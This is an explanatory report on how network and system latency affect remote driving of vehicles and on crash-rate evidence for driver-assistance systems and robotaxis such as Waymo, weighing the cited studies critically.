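Suppose a child runs into the road ahead of a remotely driven car. The camera captures the scene, software compresses the video, and a mobile network carries it to the remote centre, where a computer decodes it and displays it on a screen. The operator notices the child and presses the brake pedal. The command travels back over the network to the car's computer, which passes it to the brakes. Every stage except the operator's reaction counts as latency.

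In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) broke this loop down for a research car in Luxembourg, using steering instead of braking. Over a commercial 5G network, the whole loop averaged 499 milliseconds.

| Stage | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Camera | 120 ms |
| Preparing and compressing the pictures | 39 ms |
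| Network, car to operator | 15 ms |
| Decoding the pictures | 11 ms |
| Screen | 8 ms |
| Reading the operator's steering wheel | 5 ms |
| Processing the command at both ends | 20 ms |
| Network, operator to car | 10 ms |
| Car's steering system | 270 ms |

In a test on a stationary car, the network caused only about 5% of the delay, while the camera and the steering system caused nearly 80%. The camera and steering figures are estimates, which the team calculated by subtracting the delays of the other stages from the total. The steering might respond faster when the car is moving, because tyres then resist turning less.

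### What each latency figure covers

Published latency figures are hard to compare because they cover different parts of the loop.

One-way latency is the delay in a single direction, either from the vehicle to the operator or back. The two directions can differ a lot because video contains far more data than steering commands. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes tests with a delay of about 100 ms from the operator to the vehicle and 300 ms the other way. Researchers measure one-way latency by stamping each message with its sending time and comparing this with its arrival time, which works only if the clocks at both ends agree.

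Camera-to-screen latency, or "glass-to-glass" latency, is the time between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the operator's screen. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, measured it by pointing the car's camera at a running clock, placing the operator's screen next to that clock, and filming both. The clock on the screen lagged the real one by 202 ms on average, and the team estimated the measurement's accuracy at about 50 ms.

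Full-loop latency adds the delay between the operator's command and the vehicle's response. To measure it, Provost and colleagues attached motion sensors to the operator's steering wheel and the car's. When the car's wheel began to turn, a small lamp lit up in front of the camera, and a light sensor on the operator's screen recorded when the lamp appeared there. Satellite signals synchronized the clocks at both ends. The method is accurate to about 4 ms.

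A network round trip takes much less time than the full loop. Testouri and colleagues sent commands to their car and received the replies after 47 ms on average. With the camera-to-screen delay, the total is about a quarter of a second, excluding the steering system. The car sometimes took up to 750 ms to carry out a steering command. The team considered the system safe only below 20 km/h.

Experiments can understate latency by reporting only the delay that researchers add. In *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), the condition with "0 ms" of added latency had a measured delay of 413 ms. The paper calls this glass-to-glass latency, but the measurement ran from a steering input to a change on the screen, so it covers the full loop.

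### The extra stopping distance

For a vehicle travelling at speed v and braking at a constant deceleration a:

stopping distance = v × (reaction time + full-loop latency) + v² ÷ 2a

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a driver in the car who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 27.7 metres to stop, covering 13.9 metres before braking and 13.8 while braking. With a full-loop latency of 0.38 seconds, a remote driver who reacts and brakes the same way travels another 5.3 metres before the brakes respond and needs about 33 metres.

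If a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the driver in the car stops 2 metres short, but the remote driver's car is still travelling at 23 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

| Speed | No delay | 0.38 s full-loop latency | 0.5 s full-loop latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km/h (10 mph) | 5.9 m | 7.6 m | 8.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 27.7 m | 32.9 m | 34.6 m |
| 100 km/h | 82.9 m | 93.4 m | 96.8 m |

The calculation assumes that the operator is already driving and watching the road. An operator who first has to take over may need several seconds, as drivers in Level 3 cars do, and a few tenths of a second of latency would then be a small part of the total reaction time.

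### Why delay makes steering unstable

Transmission delay affects braking once, but it affects steering continuously, because steering is a series of small corrections. An operator who sees the car drifting left turns the wheel to the right. The picture shows no change for half a second, so the operator turns further. By the time the car appears to be coming back, it has already turned too far, and the next correction has to be larger, so the car weaves from side to side.

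In 1963, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell described how people who control a remote manipulator cope with transmission delay. The operators make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then move again. This "move-and-wait" pattern is slow but works for a robot arm, which stays where it is during the wait. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in half a second, so a remote driver can use the pattern only at very low speed.

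Delay can make steering unstable even without human error. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026), software steered a simulated car at 30 km/h using video. It completed all 30 runs with no added delay, 28 with 75 ms of added video delay, 15 with 150 ms and 11 with 225 ms. With 150 ms on the video and 75 ms on the commands, it completed 9 runs, about as many as with all 225 ms on the video. With 225 ms on the video and 100 ms on the commands, it completed 3.

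These limits apply to one steering program with fixed settings. People can anticipate the delay and slow down, so they may cope with longer delays.

### How people drive with a delay

*Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) includes a 2019 experiment in which 28 people drove in a simulator. The researchers added 0, 150 or 300 ms of delay in each direction, or 0, 300 or 600 ms for the full loop. The equipment added another 67 ms. Participants drove a slalom between pylons, followed a winding road and parked between two cars. All figures below are medians.

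| Measure | No added latency | 300 ms added to full loop | 600 ms added to full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in slalom | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Largest steering angle in slalom (limit 35°) | 23.8° | 28.0° | 35.0° |
| Speed on winding road | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Speed when parking | 4.3 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 4.0 km/h |
| Total workload score | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |

With 300 ms of added delay, drivers went more slowly in the slalom and turned the wheel further, but they were not significantly worse at keeping their position. With 600 ms, their position varied significantly more in both the slalom and on the winding road. Delay had no significant effect on parking. It therefore seems to matter most when a task needs many quick corrections. It can be a problem even at low speed, since the slalom was slower than most city driving.

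None of the participants had driven remotely before. Neumeier and colleagues suggested that trained operators could probably handle a full-loop latency below 300 ms, but they did not test trained operators.

In *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System* (Lim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), twenty people drove a simulated double lane change five times with each of seven delays, from 0 to 900 ms. Their average error in following the path was about the same from 0 to 300 ms. It was roughly 20% higher at 400 ms, 60% higher at 500 ms and almost four times as high at 900 ms.

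Lim and colleagues put the threshold at 300 ms and report that drivers hit more cones above it, but path error differed significantly from the no-delay condition only at 500 ms and above. At 900 ms, participants completed the course faster than with no delay, which suggests that many had stopped trying to steer accurately.

In Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' experiment, 25 people dealt with situations that an automated car might be unable to handle, such as roadworks, a faulty railway crossing and pedestrians getting off a bus. The researchers added 100 or 300 ms of latency and sent the video at 500 or 2,000 kilobits a second. Each participant also completed one drive with no added latency and much better video.

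Drivers reversed steering direction more often with 300 ms of added delay than with 100 ms, as one would expect if they were overcorrecting. The longer delay did not significantly change their speed. The crash rate was 2.29 times as high with the longer delay, but the confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 7.55, so it is unclear whether the longer delay caused more crashes.

These small differences are weak evidence that delay is harmless. The full loop already took 413 ms before the researchers added any delay, so the experiment had no short-delay condition. Drivers may have been struggling with the delay throughout.

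Together, the experiments suggest that driving starts to get worse when full-loop latency is between 200 and 500 ms, depending on the task. The research car in Luxembourg had a latency of about 500 ms, at the upper end of that range, even though its network was fast.

### Unsteady links and poor pictures

The delay on a mobile network also changes from moment to moment, so a driver can't learn to allow for it. Neumeier's participants drove one road on which the latency changed between sections, from 0 to 250 ms in each direction. Seventeen of the 28 complained that the delay was unpredictable. Participants rated this drive as more frustrating and mentally demanding than driving with a constant 150 ms each way.

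It is less clear whether variable delay makes people drive worse. Neumeier and colleagues could not confirm earlier findings that it does, but they compared two different roads, and drivers went much faster on the one with variable delay. Seven participants called the constant 150 ms delay unpredictable too, so they can't have recognised it as constant.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several network problems together in *Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*. Six trained research staff drove simulated cars remotely for 51 passengers, once with a good connection and once with a poor one. The poor connection's round trip averaged 300 ms and varied by about 100 ms, and 2% of the data was lost. When another car cut in, 75.8% of steering inputs were large with the poor connection, compared with 55.2% with the good one. Afterwards, the operators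 looked around less, when they should have been checking for the next hazard.

This fits the account of overcorrection, and the narrower scanning could reduce situation awareness. But the experiment had only six operators, all from the research staff, so the results may reflect a few individuals. It also can't separate the effects of delay from those of variation and lost data.

Limited bandwidth creates a trade-off between delay and picture quality. Stronger compression lets the video through a slow connection, but the operator may take longer to recognise what it shows. In a 2022 experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, which Trautmannsheimer and colleagues summarise, operators reacted significantly more slowly at the two heaviest levels of compression. They also noticed a loss of quality at a lighter level, but it did not slow them down.

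Weather and light also affect how much compression a driver can tolerate. Neumeier showed people compressed clips of real traffic, asked whether they could drive remotely with video of that quality, and analysed 70 sets of answers. At least one quality level was good enough for eight of the ten scenes, but none was good enough for a rainy suburb at night or a rainy motorway at dawn or dusk. These were opinions about short clips, but they suggest that a bandwidth limit based on sunny days would be too low.

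### Whether delay also slows the person

The stopping-distance formula uses a fixed reaction time for the operator. If delay also makes the work harder, the operator may react more slowly, and the true stopping distance would be longer than the formula gives.

There is good evidence that delay raises workload. In Neumeier's experiment, workload scores rose significantly with each increase in delay.

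In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people steered a simulated robot with a joystick while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers delayed the commands by 0 to 500 ms, in steps of 100 ms. Brain signals associated with mental effort first changed significantly between 100 and 200 ms, whereas speed and accuracy first got significantly worse between 200 and 300 ms.

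This suggests people initially make up for the delay by working harder. Chen and colleagues also concluded that mental effort reaches its limit at 400 ms, because the signals did not differ significantly between 400 and 500 ms. That is a weak argument, since an experiment with ten people could easily miss a difference.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues argue that heart measurements reveal strain before driving gets worse, but their published results are inconsistent. In their table, heart rate and the time between heartbeats both rise with latency, although a faster heart has less time between beats. The table also shows a higher heart rate with better video, while the text reports the opposite. The questionnaire is easier to interpret. Mental demand and effort were significantly higher in the worst condition than in the best, but the smaller changes in between had no clear effect.

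None of these delay experiments reports how long operators took to respond after a hazard appeared on the screen, so none tests the question directly. The increase in workload makes some slowing plausible, and the image-quality experiment shows that a poor connection can lengthen the human part of the response. If, for illustration, the operator in the earlier example took 1.2 seconds instead of 1.0, the car would travel another 2.8 metres. The formula's result is therefore best treated as a minimum when the operator's reaction time is known only from ordinary driving.

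### What delay costs in each remote job

How much a transmission delay matters depends largely on whether the remote operator supports the automated driving functions or replaces them. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*.

Suppose a lorry is blocking the lane. If a remote driver steers around it, the delay affects every correction. If the operator instead draws a path around the lorry, the vehicle follows that path and makes the corrections itself, with no network delay. The delay then matters when the vehicle sets off and whenever the path has to change. If the operator only confirms that the lorry is parked, the main risk is that the answer is out of date when it arrives.

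How quickly a remote operator's advice goes out of date depends on what it is about. In half a second, a pedestrian walks about 0.7 metres and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. Advice that a lorry is parked is still good after several seconds, but advice that a gap in traffic is big enough may already be wrong.

The vehicle can use its sensors to detect some outdated advice, but less reliably outside its operational design domain. An operator who must watch for danger there and order the vehicle to stop faces the same delay as a remote driver who brakes.

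### The companies' figures and the 300 ms limit

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these one-way latencies from the seven companies it questioned:

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
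| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the United States, 250 ms overseas | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |

Motional's two figures add up to the 0.38 seconds in the stopping-distance example, although its staff don't drive the vehicles. The companies' figures may not all include delays from the camera, the screen and the vehicle's response.

Markey's office cites Neumeier and colleagues' 2019 experiment as evidence that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has established a latency limit for remote assistance.

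The 300 ms figure is easy to misapply because the companies reported one-way latency. Neumeier and colleagues thought trained drivers could manage up to 300 ms for the full loop, and the clearest harm in their experiment came with 300 ms in each direction. If Waymo's delay is the same both ways, its domestic figure doubles to 300 ms for the round trip and its overseas figure to 500 ms. Comparing the one-way figures directly with 300 ms would make the companies' delays look better than this round-trip comparison does.

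However, the experiment tested people who were steering continuously, and most of the companies' staff only give advice. Sending the picture and returning the answer takes about 0.2 seconds longer in total for Waymo's overseas agents than for its domestic ones, but answering takes seconds. The office is right that these figures undermine Waymo's claim that distance matters less than network infrastructure, but they don't show that the extra delay makes ordinary advice unsafe. May Mobility's worst-case delay of half a second is also a minor problem for a question about a parked lorry, but it could matter a great deal for one about moving traffic.

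The driving experiments apply most directly to Tesla's remote drivers, but the company gave no latency figure. At its limit of 10 mph, half a second of delay adds only about 2.2 metres to the stopping distance. However, participants in Neumeier's slalom drove at about the same speed, and a longer delay still made their steering worse. Tesla's latency figure would therefore be more useful to regulators than any in the table.

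### Reducing the harm

A faster network may not shorten the delay much. Provost and colleagues found a median full-loop latency of 516 ms on 4G and 498 ms on 5G, a difference of only 18 ms. A faster camera or steering system could have reduced it much more. Where the network is the main problem, operators can restrict remote driving to roads with good coverage. During about an hour of driving around the centre of Ingolstadt, Germany, Neumeier measured a median network round trip of 31 ms and a maximum of 71 ms.

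Remote drivers can also compensate for the delay by slowing down. In the earlier example, a remote driver with 0.38 seconds of latency travelling at 44 km/h needs the same 27.7 metres to stop as a driver in the car travelling at 50 km/h. Neumeier's formula for adjusting speed gives a slightly lower speed of 41 km/h. His method also allows for bends, and it reduced the speed by only about 3 km/h when applied to a route in Ingolstadt with an assumed latency of 200 ms. These are calculations, and Neumeier did not test them on the road.

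This method works best if the delay is constant. Software can keep it constant by holding back data that arrives early, but this increases the average delay. The evidence on variable delay is mixed, so it is unclear how much extra delay is worth accepting to make it steadier.

A predictive display is meant to compensate for the delay by showing the operator where the car probably is now, or where it will be when the next command takes effect. It may shift the delayed picture or draw the expected path over it. Lim and colleagues report that recent methods have considerably reduced the mismatch between the delayed picture and what the operator should be seeing, but this doesn't show that people drive more safely. Han and colleagues also recommend predictive displays, along with commands such as "change lane" that leave the steering to the vehicle, but they have not yet tested either.

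Predictive displays should help more with steering than with emergencies. Software can predict the car's own movement from its speed and steering angle, but it can't show a child who has stepped into the road since the last video frame arrived.

In that kind of emergency, the vehicle has to brake by itself, since its own sensors and brakes don't depend on the network. The companies' vehicles also stop when they lose the connection, but this safeguard works less well when the connection is only moderately slow. Khalil and Kwon's software could brake if the video became too old, yet it still failed in most runs with the longer delays, presumably because a few hundred milliseconds was not enough to trigger braking. A stricter limit would stop the vehicle sooner, but would also leave more vehicles standing in the road whenever the network slowed.

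## Does more automation mean fewer crashes?

Better automation makes fewer mistakes that a person has to catch, but people tend to catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. Whether crashes rise or fall depends on which effect is larger.

### A simple model

unhandled failures per km = failures needing a human per km × chance that the human misses one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car fails once every 100 km and needs its driver to step in, and that the driver misses 1% of these failures. Two improved versions of the car fail less often, but their drivers pay less attention and miss 20% of the failures.

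| System | Failures needing a human | Share missed | Unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 per 100 km | 1% | 1 per 10,000 km |
| Much improved | 1 per 10,000 km | 20% | 1 per 50,000 km |
| Somewhat improved | 1 per 1,000 km | 20% | 1 per 5,000 km |

The much improved system has a fifth as many unhandled failures as the original. The somewhat improved one fails a tenth as often as the original but has twice as many unhandled failures. To keep unhandled failures from increasing, the failure rate has to fall by at least the same factor as the miss rate rises. Here that factor is 20, so the car could fail no more than once every 2,000 km. Laboratory experiments on being out of the loop suggest that people miss more as automation increases, but they don't give a miss rate for drivers on real roads.

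The model leaves out severity. A failure in a car park counts as much as one at 120 km/h, and many unhandled failures hurt nobody because the road is empty. The model also leaves out crashes that the automation prevents, for example by keeping the car in its lane when the driver dozes off. A system could therefore have more unhandled failures than its predecessor and still make driving safer.

Crash rates capture both the harm and the benefit, so they are better evidence than the model, as long as the comparison is fair.

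### Level 2 in Nissans and BMWs

The most careful studies of Level 2 cover Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, some with ProPILOT Assist, and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, some with Driving Assistant Plus.

In 2021 the Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate, compared insurance claims for these cars (summarised in IIHS, 2024). Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without them, and neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist reduced claims further. BMWs with warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer such claims than BMWs without them, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding Driving Assistant Plus made no significant further difference.

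Insurance claims don't show what kind of road the car was on, and many come from low-speed bumps, so claims data could miss a benefit on motorways, where people mostly use Level 2. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for such a benefit in police reports from 17 US states. She counted only crashes Level 2 could plausibly prevent, in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane, and estimated mileage from odometer readings.

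The table compares cars that had Level 2 and crash-avoidance features with cars that had only the crash-avoidance features. A rate ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile.

| Cars and crash type | Motorways: rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
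| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

On motorways, cars with ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer of these crashes than cars without it. The difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system. Below 37 mph, it centres the car in its lane only when there is a vehicle to follow. Something else about these cars or their owners therefore probably explains much of the difference.

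Better headlights may explain part of the gap in lane-departure crashes between Rogues with and without ProPILOT Assist. Rogues with the system were more likely to have good headlights, and the gap was widest in the dark, when their rate of these crashes on motorways was 43% lower. However, according to IIHS research, good headlights prevent about 15% of single-vehicle crashes at night, so they can't account for the whole gap. People who pay extra for the system may also drive more carefully.

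The slow-road check also has a weakness, because Cicchino knew how far each group of cars had travelled but not on which roads. If owners of ProPILOT Assist do more of their driving on motorways, they will have fewer crashes on slow roads simply because they spend less time there, and the study would understate any benefit on motorways. The study doesn't settle whether ProPILOT Assist prevents crashes, but it removes the main reason for thinking that it does.

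These are also early systems, and newer ones may do better. Cicchino describes a 2022 study by Leslie and colleagues that found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise. In another study, Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions. That is mildly encouraging, but hard braking is a poor substitute for crash data because a driver who fails to notice a stopped car doesn't brake at all.

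### Emergency braking is a separate feature

The evidence for automatic emergency braking, which is Level 0, is much stronger. Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead about half as often on motorways as Rogues without them, and studies of other makes found similar results. Mueller also cites a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes for systems that recognise pedestrians.

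Emergency braking requires nothing of the driver until it is needed, and most people leave it on. Researchers checked over 2,000 cars at dealerships in 2023 and found it turned on in 93% of them. By contrast, drivers had never used Super Cruise in 28% of the cars that had it, according to data Cicchino cites.

Manufacturers usually sell Level 2 systems together with emergency braking, so Level 2 can easily get credit for crashes that emergency braking prevented. In the BMWs, for example, emergency braking worked over a wider range of speeds when the car also had adaptive cruise control. The 25% reduction in claims may therefore come from better emergency braking, which is also why Cicchino did not analyse the BMWs' rear-end crashes.

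The number of crashes that motorway automation could prevent is also limited. Only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 happened on interstates and were of the types Cicchino studied, so a perfect system that drivers used half the time could prevent about 3%. The limit is higher for deaths. Mueller cites an estimate that American roads would have 17% fewer deaths and 9% fewer injuries if automation drove every interstate mile without crashing.

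### Why Tesla's figures look so good

Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with Autopilot and for driving with only its active safety features, and presents the lower rate with Autopilot as a safety benefit. The comparison is flawed mainly because the two kinds of driving happen on different roads.

In 2021, interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States but had 10% of the crashes, so crashes per mile were about three times as common on other roads. If people used a system for all their interstate driving and nowhere else, its crash rate per mile would be 68% lower than the rate for driving without it, even if the system had no effect on safety.

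Cicchino reports that Goodall (2024) adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had made them appear. Even a motorway-only comparison can mislead, because drivers use Level 2 less on sharper bends, where cars are more likely to run off the road.

Crash investigations can show how a Level 2 system fails, as they did with BlueCruise, but they don't cover the crashes that the system prevented. They can therefore identify a dangerous design without showing whether the system makes driving more dangerous overall.

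### Level 3 has almost no crash record

Nobody seems to have published a crash rate for Level 3 cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls vehicles with such systems "very rare". Mercedes-Benz first sold one to American buyers in the 2024 model year and withdrew it in January 2026, which left little time to build up mileage.

Even complete records would be hard to interpret. The Mercedes-Benz system worked only at speeds up to 40 mph, so a fair comparison would need the crash rate of people driving in the same slow motorway traffic. Serious injuries are uncommon at those speeds, and so few cars had the system that Level 3 could be twice as safe as a human driver or half as safe without the difference showing up in the records.

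The simple model can't fill the gap either. Takeover experiments give some idea of how often drivers respond too late, but there are no good public figures on how often a Level 3 car on the road needs them to respond. The case for Level 3 therefore depends on whether the car can handle every emergency until the driver is ready.

### Level 4 and Waymo's first 50 million miles

The evidence is far better for Waymo's robotaxis, because the company publishes how far they drive without a human at the wheel. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared the robotaxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. It left out motorways, which the driverless cars did not yet use.

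The hard part was deciding which crashes to count, because operators had to report even a scratched bumper, whereas people report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They counted 159, including doubtful cases. Driverless Waymo cars, which had travelled about 50 million miles, were involved in 64 of these.

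| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio, Waymo to human drivers (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Waymo hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
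| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The estimates for pedestrians and cyclists are too uncertain to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers for either group.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. Waymo divides its driving between the cities differently from human drivers, but adjusting for this changes the overall result very little. When the human rates are weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city, Waymo's crash rate is 67% lower.

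The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count is a more serious source of doubt. They call their method conservative, partly because the federal data record police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they considered clearly reportable. But the data also record it in 16% of the 577 crashes they left out, or about 92 crashes. In total, police were involved in some 180 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers counted. If they undercounted Waymo's crashes by the same proportion, Waymo's crash rate would be about 65% lower than the human rate instead of 68%. Their conclusion would still hold, but the method seems less conservative than they claim.

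The crash descriptions come from the operators. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used an AI model to identify from such reports which vehicle had struck the other. Data on the point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified this in only 7 of them. Human readers may do better, but they can't recover facts that the operator left out.

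### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo's researchers have reached similar or larger estimates with different methods. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), their most recent comparison known to have appeared in a journal, covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

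Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The last figure implies about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. The count of 3 could be slightly low, because Waymo relies on police reports to identify serious injuries and can't always get them.

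A human benchmark is the number of crashes that people would have had over the same distance. Waymo's differs from the one in the IIHS study mainly because it allows for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but their combined effect is large. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 for the wider urban area. The allowance for unreported crashes raises the human rate by only about half, so most of the gap must come from differences in where and when people were driving.

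Despite this, the two sources report similar overall reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%. Waymo's method also counts more of its own cars' minor injuries, which offsets much of the effect of the higher benchmark.

Time of day matters too, since people crash more at night. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used traffic data to adjust for this over 127 million miles in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. They found that people driving at the same times and places as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver.

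| Outcome, adjusted for time and place | Waymo compared with human drivers (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% (−77% to −88%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | −86% (−80% to −93%) |
| Serious or fatal injury | −90% (−78% to −100%) |

These intervals account for chance variation in the number of crashes but not for errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong estimate of how many injuries go unreported.

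Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most and have better brakes and crash-avoidance features. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of human drivers in recent models. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than these drivers. Compared with human drivers in all cars, the reductions were 88% and 92%, so having newer vehicles explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

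### What Waymo's record cannot settle

There is still little evidence on deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is about six, and a fleet would need to have no more than one fatal crash to be clearly safer than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report deaths separately.

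Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, objected to Waymo's message that it was already saving lives. He estimated that Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. That estimate no longer applies, because Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week and has grown rapidly since. The evidence still doesn't show that Waymo is saving lives, although the large drop in serious injuries makes a higher death rate than that of human drivers unlikely.

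The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for judging what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers can't easily calculate their crash rate.

The results also apply only to the places and conditions in the data. Waymo's comparisons still leave out motorways, and the cities covered get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports a similar concern among analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

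### Other Level 4 operators

Waymo's record provides little evidence about its competitors' safety. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track. It had only 6 of the 14 driving abilities they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. These results don't measure its crash rate on public roads, but they suggest that Level 4 systems can differ widely in quality.

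Crash counts are available for most commercial operators, but mileage is not. Teoh and colleagues counted the crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough to report. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 50, Zoox had 10, and all the smaller operators combined had 10. Without mileage, it is unclear whether Zoox's 10 crashes reflect safe driving or very little driving. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

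Vehicles with a safety driver on board accounted for 41 of the 159 reportable crashes, not counting a few that also had a remote operator. Even if their mileage were known, their crash rate would measure the system and the driver together. A low rate could mean that the automation is good or that the safety driver keeps preventing crashes, as in the simple model. The rate would therefore be a poor guide to how safe the vehicle would be without the driver.

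Jang was able to include all operators by comparing types of crash instead of crash counts. Among driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the share among human crashes. Single-vehicle crashes were also relatively rare. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, whereas human drivers hit and are hit equally often. Excluding Waymo, the ratio was about one to seven, with a very wide margin of error.

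This is some evidence that other companies' vehicles also rarely run into the car ahead. But it doesn't show how often they crash, because a fleet could have the same mix of crash types and ten times as many crashes.

### Risk to passengers, other people and from human error

Waymo's safety benefit seems to be greater for people inside its cars than for people in other vehicles. Airbags deployed in its own cars 95% less often than in the human benchmark, while crashes in which any vehicle's airbags deployed were 82% less common. Subtracting the first group of crashes from the second leaves those in which airbags deployed only in another vehicle, and these were about 56% less common. In many of them, someone probably drove into the back of a Waymo, since front airbags protect the people in the striking car.

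Rear-end collisions are also where Waymo's injury figures improve least.

| Crashes with an injury, to June 2026 | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

A driverless car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, although braking unexpectedly could make a rear-end crash more likely. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had an estimated 40% fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers, but the true difference could be close to zero.

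For cyclists, the estimated benefit depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 65 injury crashes with cyclists over the 271 million miles its cars drove, so its 9 are an 86% reduction. The human rate in the IIHS study implies only about 14 police-reported cyclist crashes of any severity over the same distance, which would make the reduction about a third. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the truth because its cars spend so much time in dense districts with many cyclists, but the 86% is less certain than it looks.

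Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because they have no passengers to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody on board. Only 6 of those 31 involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74% instead of 81%. The difference matters for judging how well the cars drive, but having fewer people at risk still benefits the public.

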